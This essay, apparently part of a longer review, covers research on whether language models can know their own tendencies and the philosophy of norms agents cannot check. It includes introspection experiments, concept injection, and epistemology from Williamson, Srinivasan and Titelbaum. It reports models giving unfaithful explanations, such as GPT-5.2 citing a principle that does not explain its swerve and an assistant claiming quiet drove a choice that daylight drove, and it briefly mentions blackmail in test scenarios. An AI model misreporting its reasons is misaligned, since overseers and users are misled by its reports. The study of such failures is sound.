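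A check on the wording suggests a possible explanation. In one version, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. Models tended to answer the personal question with a policy, "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency. A model that answers with a policy may be stating a norm it accepts, when the judge wanted to know the rule it actually follows. The flat-picking assistant might be doing the same when it says "I put quiet first". To get an estimate instead, a judge could ask how many of the next hundred clients will get the quieter flat.

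The study also tested whether models can learn from a record. A separate model made better use of a model's history than that model did, but it might have just been better at reading histories. So the researchers had each of six models read the histories of all six. The models' predictions reached .24 when they read their own history and .25 when they read other models' histories. An assistant would therefore learn about itself from a log, but another model would learn just as much about the assistant from the same log.

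Records that a model generates for the purpose seem less reliable. When the researchers had a model write new scenarios from the descriptions, behaviour in those scenarios had a correlation of only .14 with behaviour on the real tests overall, though it was .56 for blackmail and similar acts. The assistant's forty test choices might do better, because pairs of flats are much easier to invent than realistic scenarios in which someone is under pressure, but a judge shouldn't assume that they will.

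Blandfort and Pawar tried to train four models to describe their own behaviour accurately. They measured how often each model answered yes to many kinds of question, then trained it on those rates. The models became much better at predicting how often they would say yes to kinds of question they had not trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −.17 to about .7. But the training also changed how the models behaved, and Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, ended up partly describing its behaviour before training. Self-reports about demographic bias improved in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for training having made the models' behaviour more typical. Self-reports about factual accuracy and giving in to users did not improve consistently.

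Another kind of training taught the models to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports of how it tends to act and its behaviour across situations moved only from .18 to .19.

### Evidence that models have some inside knowledge

The single-prompt training followed an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). *Looking Inward* describes training one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records. If the records were the only source of information, the two should have predicted equally well. In every case tested, the model predicting itself did better, which suggested that it was using something besides the records. It might have worked out its answer internally and then reported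 the result. That would give it an advantage over the other model without a general picture of its own tendencies.

More recent evidence comes from models that had no special training for the task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

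gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the average gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any plausible explanation might help a little, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The Gemma 3 models had the smallest advantage, which cannot come from rereading their reasoning because they do not write it out before they answer. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% from their own explanations and 28.0% from those of models from other families, so another model could supply most of the useful information.

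About 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices spared the women, but the principle it cited explains only the first.

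In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection, which puts a known thought into a model so that the researcher doesn't have to find out what the model is really thinking. To make a pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during a conversation in which the prompt had explained that someone might inject thoughts, and asked what the model noticed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best network layer and injection strength. In the "all caps" case, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

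In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that point, it claimed to have meant the word. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, as introspection should. The experiment also shows that internal evidence can mislead, because the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

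Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation. Even in the successful trials, the models may have invented much of what they then said about the injected thought.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Binder and colleagues asked about a single response, Mayne and colleagues about a decision and its near neighbours, and Lindsey about a state present at that moment. *Strangers to Themselves* asked for rates across many situations. It offers the hypothesis that training can connect a model's report to the response it is about to give because the model's internal activity contains information about that response as it processes the prompt. On this hypothesis, no single moment of processing contains the rate at which the model gives such responses. The rate exists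 only in the sense that the network would produce it if someone ran it many times.

If this is right, "I put quiet first" is hard for the assistant to know because it is a claim about all its recommendations. "Daylight is swaying me in this case" should be easier. Plunkett and colleagues asked about particular pairs of options, which may partly explain why their models' reports were much better than those in *Strangers to Themselves*. It can't be the full explanation, since their models also gave fairly consistent weights for each character, and a consistent weight is a tendency.

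*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that some positive results don't show introspection. It counts a report as introspective only if the report depends on more than the input and the model represents something about its own states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold would often be right, but it wouldn't represent that state as its own.

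One type of experiment that Singh and colleagues examined computes a label from a model's internal states and then tests whether the model can predict that label for new sentences. They gave a simple classifier only the input words, before the network had processed them, and it predicted the labels as well as the models had. In another version, they shuffled the categories that defined the labels, so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. The models had therefore probably been classifying the sentences in the original experiment.

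Concept injection passes the first requirement, because the prompt contains no sign of the injected concept. To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but said in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, also reported injections in many of these trials. When they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, they still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. They seem to have noticed that something was odd, but not where the oddness came from. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), similarly argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Neither finding shows what Lindsey's Claude models were doing, since Singh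 and colleagues could not run their test on them.

A sense that something is odd would be little use to the flat-picking assistant anyway. Its preference for daylight is present in every recommendation, so a check for unusual states would never flag it.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to the assistant's situation. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with OpenAI's models, and saved copies during training. An early copy already chose well, with a correlation of .82 between the preferences it followed and those the team wanted. But it could not report most of the preferences it was using, and its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. In a later copy, the first correlation was .92 and the second was .83, although nobody had trained the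 model to describe itself.

The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the network. They call a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A lucky guess can be faithful without being grounded. To measure grounding, they trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, with one of each pair on top of the early copy and the other on top of the late one. They then estimated which parts of each module mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of .34 in the models with accurate reports and .08 in the models with inaccurate reports. Switching on the parts that mattered for one task also restored the other, and this took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate models.

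Where a preference is located in the network seems to matter too. In the late copy, the layers that held the preferences came earlier, perhaps early enough for the mechanism that produces reports to use them. The team tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. When training could change all 40 of its layers, the model learned to choose well but not to describe its preferences. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate. Two systems with the same preferences can therefore differ in whether they can report them, for reasons unrelated to how carefully they answer.

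The similarity measure can't yet settle an individual case, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A high score is good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score is weak evidence that it isn't. The method also needed models whose preferences the researchers had installed themselves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. A judge therefore can't assume that an assistant had or lacked privileged access, and needs evidence about the particular error.

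### Grades of detectability

A judge can assign one of five grades to an error.

| Grade | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | Nothing the agent contains or can obtain would reveal the error | Different methods of inspection fail, and the agent had no useful record and no way to make one |
| Contained only | Researchers can read the information from the agent's internal states, but its self-reports do not depend on it | A classifier or an intervention finds the information, and the agent's reports miss it under several ways of asking |
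| Detectable from a record | The agent could find the error as an outsider would | The agent had access to a record or could make one, and it draws the right conclusion when it uses it |
| Detectable by introspection | The agent's self-reports depend on the relevant internal state | Its reports beat outsiders who have equal information and computing, and change when researchers change the state |
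| Readily detectable | The agent would normally notice the error in ordinary use | It succeeds most of the time without special prompting and gives few false alarms |

"Out of reach" is the hardest grade to establish because a classifier that finds nothing may just be a poor classifier. The forged noise survey is an easy case because the information was never in the system. When a preference shapes the agent's own decisions, information about it must be in the system in some form, so the error is at least "contained".

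An agent's grade can differ from one error to another, and the judge should report how often the agent detects the error as well as how it does so. Calling an error "detectable by introspection" would be misleading if the judge left out that the agent notices it only one time in five, and only under the best laboratory conditions. Even people may lack perfect access to their own states, and some philosophers argue that there is no condition an agent can always know it is in. If a judge required perfect access before calling an error detectable, there might be no errors that qualify.

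As described so far, the assistant's error is contained only, since it has no log. But it might have been able to make a record by trying out choices on invented flats. Because the assistant is software, the judge can settle this by giving fresh copies the same tools and the same amount of computing, telling them to test themselves, and counting how many discover that they favour daylight. If most of them do, the original could have found its error from such a record, provided that it had the opportunity to run the test. But the copies may remember that they are supposed to put quiet first and choose accordingly throughout the test. The test would then only confirm their mistake, and the error would stay contained.

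## Deciding whether a norm applies to an agent that cannot tell whether it complies

Suppose the judge's test with fresh copies fails, so the assistant could not have found out that it favours daylight. It knows that its clients want quiet first, but it cannot tell that it is breaking that norm. Many internalists would accept some version of the defence that a rule cannot bind an agent that cannot tell whether it complies. Most externalists would say that the norm applies and that the assistant may have an excuse.

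### Why norms might have to be followable

Internalists want norms whose conditions an agent can always check, partly because they think a norm should help the agent decide what to do as well as help others judge its performance. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, collects versions of this demand from ethics and epistemology. Frank Jackson, for instance, objected that the fact that an act will have the best results can't guide action, because a guide has to be present to the agent's mind in some way. The usual response is to rewrite the norm in terms of the agent's own states, so "do what will have the best results" becomes "do what you believe will have the best results". The assistant's norm would become "recommend the flat that seems to you best for someone who wants quiet".

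Internalists also appeal to blame. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross held that the idea of an obligation involves the idea that failing to meet it is blameworthy. If so, a competent agent who knows a norm should never be able to break it blamelessly. Srinivasan calls this claim the Alignment View. On this view, the only excuses are incapacity and ignorance of the norm. The view therefore requires norms whose conditions the agent can always check, since otherwise an agent could blamelessly break a norm through an innocent mistake about the facts.

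BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant, illustrates what internalists think goes wrong without such norms. Norman's belief about the President is true and reliably formed, but from his own point of view it is an unfounded hunch. BonJour argued that thinkers have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that Norman neglects this duty by believing something that, as far as he knows, he has no reliable way of finding out. Srinivasan (2020) points out in *Radical Externalism* that this standard is demanding, because it requires thinkers to have reason to believe that their beliefs have a reliable source. Most internalists require only that thinkers be aware of their grounds. Norman fails that test too if his power gives him no inner sign, such as a mental image of the President.

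The victim of a deceiving demon has the opposite problem. In *Internalism Re-explained*, Wedgwood imagines someone on a bus from London to Oxford, and a second person with exactly the same experiences, memories and background beliefs, nearly all of them caused by an evil demon. The second person forms beliefs about the world unreliably. Yet there seems to be a sense in which he too ought to believe that he is on the bus, since nothing else would be as rational for him to believe. A norm that permits only reliably formed beliefs forbids the victim's belief and permits Norman's, and internalists think both results are wrong.

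The flat-picking assistant is more like the demon's victim. All its evidence supports "I put quiet first", but the process that produces this belief is unreliable.

### The externalist reply

Goldman (1999), in *Internalism Exposed*, argues that internalism does not follow from the idea that justification is a matter of duty and guidance. *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification* defends the opposite view, that anyone who accepts this idea is committed to internalism. Wedgwood explains part of Goldman's objection with a loaded gun. Someone who fires it may deserve blame if they could have found out it was loaded by looking or asking, even though reflection alone could not have told them. So even if people deserve blame only for failing to respond to facts they could have known, those facts need not be knowable by reflection. By the same reasoning, if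 the assistant had a log of its recommendations and ignored it, it could be faulted for an error that introspection could not have revealed.

Another externalist reply is that a theory of justification does not have to guide anyone. According to *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, one form of reliabilism gives the conditions under which a belief someone already holds is justified, not instructions for deciding what to believe. On this view, it is no objection to the theory that nobody can follow it, just as it is no objection to an examiner's marking scheme that candidates cannot consult it during the exam.

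Externalists often say that the demon's victim has unjustified beliefs but a good excuse for them. Wedgwood contrasts killing in self-defence, which may be justified, with killing because one has gone insane, which is at most excusable. It seems wrong to group the demon's victim with the insane killer when he handles his evidence as well as anyone could. Wedgwood holds that "rational" is an internalist evaluation and "correct" an externalist one, so the victim's belief can be both rational and incorrect.

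Srinivasan gives cases that suggest the opposite verdicts. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a pleasant dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot point to anything he did. He is, and she picked up on subtle cues without being aware of them. Like Norman, she has a reliable sensitivity she doesn't know she has, but her belief seems justified. Radha, whose husband beats her, believes that she deserves it. Everyone she trusts agrees, and she still believes it after careful reflection. Like the demon's victim, she has done her best with misleading evidence, but Srinivasan finds it natural to call her belief excused and unnatural to call it justified.

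Johnson King, whom Littlejohn quotes in *Externalism Explained*, disagrees about Radha. On her reading, an internalist who calls Radha's belief justified is only crediting Radha for doing her best, not approving of the ideology that misled her. That is a fair defence of the internalist verdict, but it doesn't explain why Nour should seem better off than Norman. If intuitions about such similar cases conflict, internalists must rely more on the arguments from guidance and blame, which both assume that an agent can always know at least its own mind.

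### Williamson's argument about feeling cold

A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that almost no conditions are luminous. He argued that even feeling cold is not, though it seems odd to suppose that someone could feel cold and be unable to tell. Srinivasan (2013) sets out and defends his argument in *Are We Luminous?*.

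A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into milliseconds and consider four claims:

1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. She does not feel cold at noon.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.

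These claims cannot all be true. By claims 1 and 3, she knows at dawn that she feels cold. By claim 4, she still feels cold a millisecond later, and by claim 3 she knows that too. If dawn is at six, repeating these two steps about 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. Since claims 1 and 2 are true in the story, either claim 3 or claim 4 must be false. Williamson rejects claim 3, the claim that feeling cold is luminous.

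The argument for claim 4 assumes that knowledge has to be safe from error. Suppose you look out of the window and correctly believe that it is raining, but a prankster has put a screen outside showing a film of rain. You don't know that it is raining, because you would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. The woman is in a similar position in the last millisecond in which she feels cold. Her belief is true, but she could easily have had the same belief when it was false.

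The philosopher Selim Berker objected that her belief that she feels cold might stop at exactly the moment the feeling does, in which case she never has a false belief. Srinivasan replies that the woman is disposed to go on believing that she feels cold just after she has stopped, much as someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Even if by luck her belief stops in time, it could easily have continued, and that is enough to make her earlier belief unsafe.

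Berker's objection is stronger if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are linked by their nature, so that neither can outlast the other. Williamson answers by appealing to degrees of confidence. A millisecond after the belief and the feeling end together, the woman is still almost as confident that she feels cold, though her confidence is now misplaced. On his stricter version of the safety requirement, misplaced confidence in such a similar case is enough to show that, a moment earlier, she did not know that she felt cold.

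A defender of luminosity can still deny that neighbouring milliseconds are similar in the relevant way, and Srinivasan admits that nothing forces them to stop denying it. *Anti-luminosity* argues that Williamson's argument fails, but that a simpler one shows that people do not always know whether they feel cold. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, objects that even if such an argument succeeds for mental states, mental events and processes might still be luminous. That could matter for a model, since making a particular recommendation is an event, whereas giving daylight more weight than quiet is a standing state.

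Williamson's argument shows only that people can be ignorant near a boundary, which is consistent with the woman knowing at dawn that she is freezing. Even a much more self-aware assistant would face the same limit. If engineers gradually shifted its weights from 60 for quiet and 20 for light to the reverse, at some point quiet would only just outweigh light. "I put quiet first" would then be true, but the assistant would not know it. The assistant in the flat case is far from that boundary, and its ignorance has a different cause.

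### How every norm can be broken by bad luck

Srinivasan's argument about norms requires only that agents cannot tell in borderline cases whether a condition holds. A norm of the form "S ought to do this if and only if C holds" is lucid if a competent agent who knows the norm can always tell which of the available acts comply with it. To do so, the agent must always be able to know whether C holds. If Williamson is right, no interesting condition meets this requirement, so there are no lucid norms.

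Rewriting the norm around the agent's own states does not help. "Do what you believe will have the best results" has a condition about the agent's beliefs, and an agent cannot always tell what it believes. The objection that internalists raise against externalist norms therefore applies to their own as well. *Luminosity Regained* draws a similar consequence for rationality: if Williamson's argument is sound, it can be irrational to believe something even when the believer is in no position to know that it is. (Mentalists escape this particular objection because they never promised access.)

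Srinivasan's main example is Fred, who is choosing between two charities and knows he ought to give to the more effective one. He researches them thoroughly, and his evidence suggests that Charity B is more effective, when in fact Charity A is. Fred gives to Charity B and so breaks the norm, although he did everything he could to comply.

Philosophers who write about moral luck usually discuss people whose acts turn out badly, such as a man who gives his sick dog a medicine that he has good reason to think will save it, but it kills the dog. Fred's bad luck is different because his donation itself breaks the norm, whatever happens afterwards. He controlled whether he gave to Charity B, but not whether doing so was a violation. Srinivasan thinks that blame depends on the quality of a person's will, and Fred's was good, so he is not to blame. A conscientious agent can break any norm that is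 not lucid in this way. If no norms are lucid, the Alignment View is false of all of them, and anyone who insists on it has to conclude that there are no genuine norms.

The argument covers only agents who know the norm but cannot tell whether its condition holds. Fred knows that he ought to choose the more effective charity but is wrong about which one that is. Srinivasan grants, only for the sake of argument, that blameless ignorance of the norm itself can also be an excuse. So one cannot use Fred's case to excuse a donor who thinks effectiveness does not matter.

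She also assumes that innocent ignorance of the facts is an excuse. An apparent counterexample is someone who promises to meet a friend at the airport and then forgets. When the plane lands, they are in no position to know that they should be there, but they still seem blameworthy. Srinivasan replies that whether they are blameworthy depends on why they forgot, since a blow to the head would excuse them but negligence would not. The assistant knows what its clients want and is wrong only about its own weighting, so it resembles Fred. But an assistant that could have tested itself and never did would be more like the person who forgot through negligence.

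Nothing in Fred's case suggests that the norm did not apply to him, since he could not have broken it otherwise. If the assistant's case is the same, its inability to detect the error may excuse it, but the clients' norm still applies. To deny that the norm applies, the assistant's defender would have to claim that norms must guide the agents they apply to.

### How much guidance is enough

Srinivasan doubts that guidance requires lucidity. One rule for a Passover meal is to lay one more place than there will be guests. If a guest fails to turn up, the host will have laid the wrong number without being able to know it. It would still be strange to say that nobody can follow the rule. Wedgwood makes the same point about the instruction to add salt when the water boils, which a cook can follow without being certain to notice every time it boils. Even the logical rule "from 'p and q', infer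 p" is too hard to apply when the sentence is complicated enough.

Some norms seem to give guidance even though nobody can check their conditions. Srinivasan imagines a norm that requires people with lottery tickets to buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow. None of them can know today whether they will win. But they all know they will probably lose, so they know they can probably comply by not buying the car.

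If a norm only has to be usable in most ordinary situations, externalist norms qualify too. People often know that their eyesight is reliable, for example, and can apply a reliabilist norm to what they see. An internalist could insist that a norm must also be usable in difficult situations, including that of the demon's victim. Srinivasan accepts that this would count against reliabilism, but the Ferrari norm suggests that a norm can guide people without meeting that requirement. The clients' norm also gives the assistant some guidance. When two flats differ only in noise, the assistant can tell which one to recommend.

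Internalists might claim only that their norms guide agents more often than externalist norms do and are harder to break blamelessly. Srinivasan does not object in principle to this comparison of degree. But internalists who rely on it can no longer reject a norm simply because it sometimes fails to guide, and they need evidence that their own norms do better.

In *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, Bradley (2026) offers a more ambitious defence. He accepts that people do not always know their own minds, and that no ordinary internalist norm can guide an agent in every situation. But this does not imply that there are situations in which no internalist norm can guide an agent. Similarly, each mountain might have been climbed by someone even if no one has climbed them all.

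His toy example is the norm "if you are cold, you ought to dance". A person who is only just cold may be unable to tell that she is, and then she cannot use the norm. But she can tell that she is not hot, so she can use a weaker norm, such as "if you are not hot, you may dance". Whatever her state, she can know some fact about it, and some norm will have that fact as its condition.

Bradley then combines these norms into one long list, which he calls the Uber-norm. Each entry specifies what an agent ought to do if the total evidence it knows about has a certain content. The list always applies, because an agent always has some total evidence of this kind, however little. It is less clear that the list always guides the agent, because the woman may know that she is cold without knowing that this is all the evidence she has, in which case she cannot tell which entry applies to her. Bradley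 replies that she only has to know that she is cold. She can respond to the right entry without being able to identify it, just as people follow rules of grammar that they could not state.

This reply keeps a link between internalist norms and guidance, but it also lets externalists argue that if an agent can be guided by something it cannot identify, Nour's unconscious sensitivity to racism can guide her too. Bradley suggests that the privileged states may differ in being well integrated with the rest of the agent, especially with the systems that control behaviour. He describes someone who can say only that a pointer is between 52 and 54, but who reaches straight for 53. On his view, this person implicitly knows where the pointer is, and even implicitly knows that they know it.

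The flat-picking assistant is an awkward case for this suggestion. Its preference for daylight controls its recommendations but is missing from what it says, a mismatch much like the one between the person's hand and their words. If control over behaviour is enough for implicit knowledge, the assistant may know implicitly that it puts daylight first, and an internalist could then fault it for that preference. It seems more natural to say that a preference can drive a choice without the agent knowing about it in any sense. But then implicit knowledge requires more than control over behaviour, and internalists would need to say what else it requires.

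Bradley thinks a similar argument could restore the link between norms and blame, but he develops only the argument about guidance, so his defence does not change Fred's case.

### When inner conditions are harder to know

An internalist who claims that inner norms guide people more often than outer ones assumes that people know their own minds better than their surroundings. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that this is often false, because people make large mistakes about their current conscious experience even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully.

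Most people Schwitzgebel asks think they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of their desk. But the eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of where it is looking, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. If you keep your eyes fixed on a point ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you will have to move it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen. This test measures eyesight, and experience could in principle be richer than what the eye takes in. But when people practise attending to the parts of a scene they are not looking at, most decide they were wrong about their experience too. Schwitzgebel suspects they make the original mistake because they look straight at each object when they ask themselves whether they see it clearly.

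Schwitzgebel's other examples involve emotion and thought. When his wife says that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks for anger in himself and finds none, but she is usually right. At a 2002 seminar, philosophers of mind spent a week on questions including whether thinking has a distinctive feel beyond any accompanying images and emotions. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight disagreed. Schwitzgebel points out that they would have had no such trouble agreeing about the seminar table.

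Schwitzgebel accepts that some experiences, such as a severe pain or a patch of bright red in the centre of vision, are hard to get wrong. Other philosophers question some of the evidence against introspection. Peels, for example, argues that experiments in which people fail to notice obvious objects or changes either do not test introspection or do not show it to be unreliable. Schwitzgebel's examples also concern experiences, whereas the norms that internalists propose mostly concern beliefs and evidence, so his findings do not show that people are equally bad at knowing what they believe. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a norm becomes easier to follow when it is rewritten in terms of inner states. For example, an assistant with a noise survey in its prompt can probably follow "recommend the flat with the lowest decibel reading" more reliably than "recommend the flat that seems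 quietest to you".

### A norm for the reasons a model gives

Suppose a developer gives the assistant the norm "state a reason only if it affected your decision". The assistant recommends the bright flat above the bus stop and tells the client that it chose the flat for its quiet. A judge reruns the case with different noise levels and finds that the recommendation stays the same. By an externalist standard, the assistant broke the norm, and its inability to know this is at most an excuse. An internalist who requires norms to be checkable would change the norm to "state a reason only if it seems to you to have affected your decision", and the assistant complied with that version.

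The rewritten norm depends on an inner condition that people also find hard to judge. Wedgwood describes two possible cases in which a person holds the same belief for the same reasons, but can identify those reasons by reflection in only one. Schwitzgebel argues that people are wrong about their experiences, and treats not knowing why one chose a pair of socks as a separate and more familiar failing. If knowing one's reasons is this difficult, a norm that relies on how those reasons seem will permit many false explanations.

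Unlike Fred's norm, the developer's norm only forbids certain statements, so the assistant can always comply by giving no reason. Srinivasan discusses a similar case in which Arthur may eat a cake if and only if someone baked it for him, so he cannot break the norm if he leaves the cake alone. Such norms seem to put compliance back under the agent's control, but Srinivasan answers that an agent with misleading evidence can still be unlucky, because it has no warning to hold back. She adds that doing nothing is rarely a real option, since people are always doing or believing something.

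Her point about misleading evidence applies to the assistant, which has no hint that its self-description is false. Her other point is weaker for a model, because people cannot stop having beliefs about their surroundings, but a model can say "I can't tell which feature decided it". If its developer tells it that models often describe their own tendencies wrongly, its evidence no longer clearly supports a confident explanation, and "I chose it for its quiet" would be hard to defend even by the internalist standard.

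The developer has good reason to use the externalist version for grading explanations. The assistant's sincerity does not help a client who relies on a false explanation. Littlejohn makes a similar argument about using force to defend someone. If a person reasonably mistakes an innocent stranger for an attacker, the stranger keeps the right not to be harmed, and bystanders who know the truth should take the stranger's side. Under the internalist version, a model could also get full marks for faithfully reporting its impression of its own reasons, even if that impression had no connection with its decisions.

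During a conversation, the assistant needs an instruction it can use. The developer might tell it to cite a feature of the flat as its reason only after checking that its recommendation would change if that feature changed, and otherwise to say that it is unsure. Consequentialists similarly distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure people should use to decide. Srinivasan warns that no procedure is lucid either, so they differ only in degree. The assistant might carry out its check badly, just as its copies might in the judge's test, but it could follow the instruction more often than the bare norm.

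Norms may not apply to language models at all. Littlejohn holds that they apply only to creatures that others can hold accountable. An adult who climbs through a neighbour's window to nap on the couch may have done something unjustified, but a cat that does the same has not, because it has no responsibilities. If models are like cats in this respect, the clients' norm applies to the company that runs the assistant, and the assistant has not broken it. The assistant would then be exempt even from norms it could easily check, so its inability to detect the error would not be the reason for the exemption.

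## Deciding whether a mistake about rationality is itself irrational

Fred, who gave to the less effective charity, knew which norm applied to him but was wrong about a fact. People can also be wrong about the standards of good reasoning. A gambler may think that a run of reds makes black more likely, and that anyone who reasons differently is irrational. Misleading evidence can make almost any false belief rational, but Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that false beliefs about rationality are an exception. His Fixed Point Thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality".

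The thesis covers only a priori claims, which a person could in principle settle by reflection alone. If you misread what Frank wrote on a napkin and so wrongly believe that it states a requirement of rationality, your mistake is about what he wrote, and it may be perfectly reasonable.

### From a ban on akrasia to the Fixed Point Thesis

Akrasia is traditionally acting against one's own judgement, and epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it. "It's raining, but it's irrational for me to think so" sounds incoherent, and many philosophers assume that nobody could rationally believe it. Titelbaum's premise, the Akratic Principle, is that rationality never permits someone to hold an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in their current situation. The principle rules out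 the combination but doesn't specify whether to give up the attitude or the belief that it is forbidden.

Titelbaum assesses everything a person believes and intends at one time as a single overall state. Rationality requires an attitude if every flawless state contains it, and forbids an attitude if no flawless state does. He then argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that rationality requires a certain belief in your situation, but also permits you to think that it forbids that belief.
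2. Then at least one flawless state contains your mistake about rationality.
3. That state also contains the required belief, because every flawless state does.
4. So the state contains a belief together with the thought that rationality forbids it.
5. By the Akratic Principle, no such state is flawless, which contradicts step 2.

It is therefore never rational to think that rationality forbids what it in fact requires. This is surprising because the premise concerns only how attitudes fit together, yet the conclusion rules out a particular false belief, however good the evidence for it seems.

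The full thesis also covers other mistakes, such as thinking that rationality requires what it forbids. Titelbaum argues that any sensible theory that excused these would have to excuse the first kind too. The thesis also extends to mistakes about what is rational in situations other than one's own, and this extension needs a separate argument.

Suppose it were a rule of rationality to believe whatever a trustworthy expert tells you. An expert then tells you that it is irrational to believe anything on the basis of testimony. If you follow the rule, you will hold a belief that you consider irrational. An exception for testimony that contradicts the rule would handle this case, but not one in which the expert says "either testimony is never a rational basis for belief, or you have no hands". That statement doesn't contradict the rule, but you can see your hands, so you can infer from it that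 testimony is never a rational basis for belief. Titelbaum concludes that testimony can never make it rational to believe an a priori falsehood about rationality. He considers limiting the exception to falsehoods about one's current situation, but rejects this as ad hoc because the reflection that reveals what one's own situation requires works equally well for other situations.

### The parallel with logic

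Titelbaum came to the thesis through logical omniscience, the requirement that a rational agent be certain of every logical truth. Bayesian theories include this requirement because they treat degrees of confidence as probabilities and give every logical truth a probability of 1. A similar result follows from a more modest principle. It seems irrational to be more confident of one claim than of another that follows from it, as when someone is more confident that a baseball team will win the World Series than that it will play in it. Since every logical truth follows from every claim in classical logic, this principle requires a rational agent to be at least as confident of each logical truth as of anything else.

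One objection is that some logical truths are too complicated for anyone to recognise. Titelbaum is willing to limit the demand for certainty to truths that are obvious enough to the agent, but he argues that no theory can drop it altogether and still require consistency. Suppose everyone knows that Socrates is human, and a theory lets someone give a probability of only 0.9 to "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal". The theory then also lets them give 0.8 to "all humans are mortal" and 0.7 to "Socrates is mortal", which is the kind of inconsistency it was supposed to forbid. The rule about consistency and the demand for certainty about the conditional therefore each require the other. Titelbaum thinks that each requirement of rationality is similarly tied to the proposition that states it.

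The objection about reach also applies to the Fixed Point Thesis, since some truths about rationality may be beyond an agent's grasp. Titelbaum replies that if rationality requires only what is accessible to the agent, then an agent who is required to hold a belief already has what is needed to see that requirement. This seems too quick. An agent who can see by arithmetic alone that a column of figures adds up to 95 still needs a view about rationality to see that believing the total is rationally required. Philosophers who have every relevant fact about a lottery still disagree about whether ticket-holders are rationally required to believe they will lose.

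### Field's puzzle

Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, presents the problem as three plausible claims that conflict:

1. The requirements of rationality apply to every agent in every situation.
2. One of them is a ban on akrasia, so nobody may believe that rationality requires a certain belief while failing to hold that belief.
3. It can be rational to be mistaken about any subject, including what rationality requires.

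Titelbaum's example of a student named Jane shows how the three claims conflict. Jane believes that it is false that either the train or the bus is late. Her logic teacher, who is usually right, mistakenly teaches her that anyone with that belief must also believe that the bus is late. (Jane's own example would need to be complicated enough to hide the inconsistency.) By the third claim, she can rationally accept this. If she keeps her original belief, the second claim then requires her to believe that the bus is late. But by the first claim, the ordinary rule against inconsistent beliefs still applies to her, so she must not believe it.

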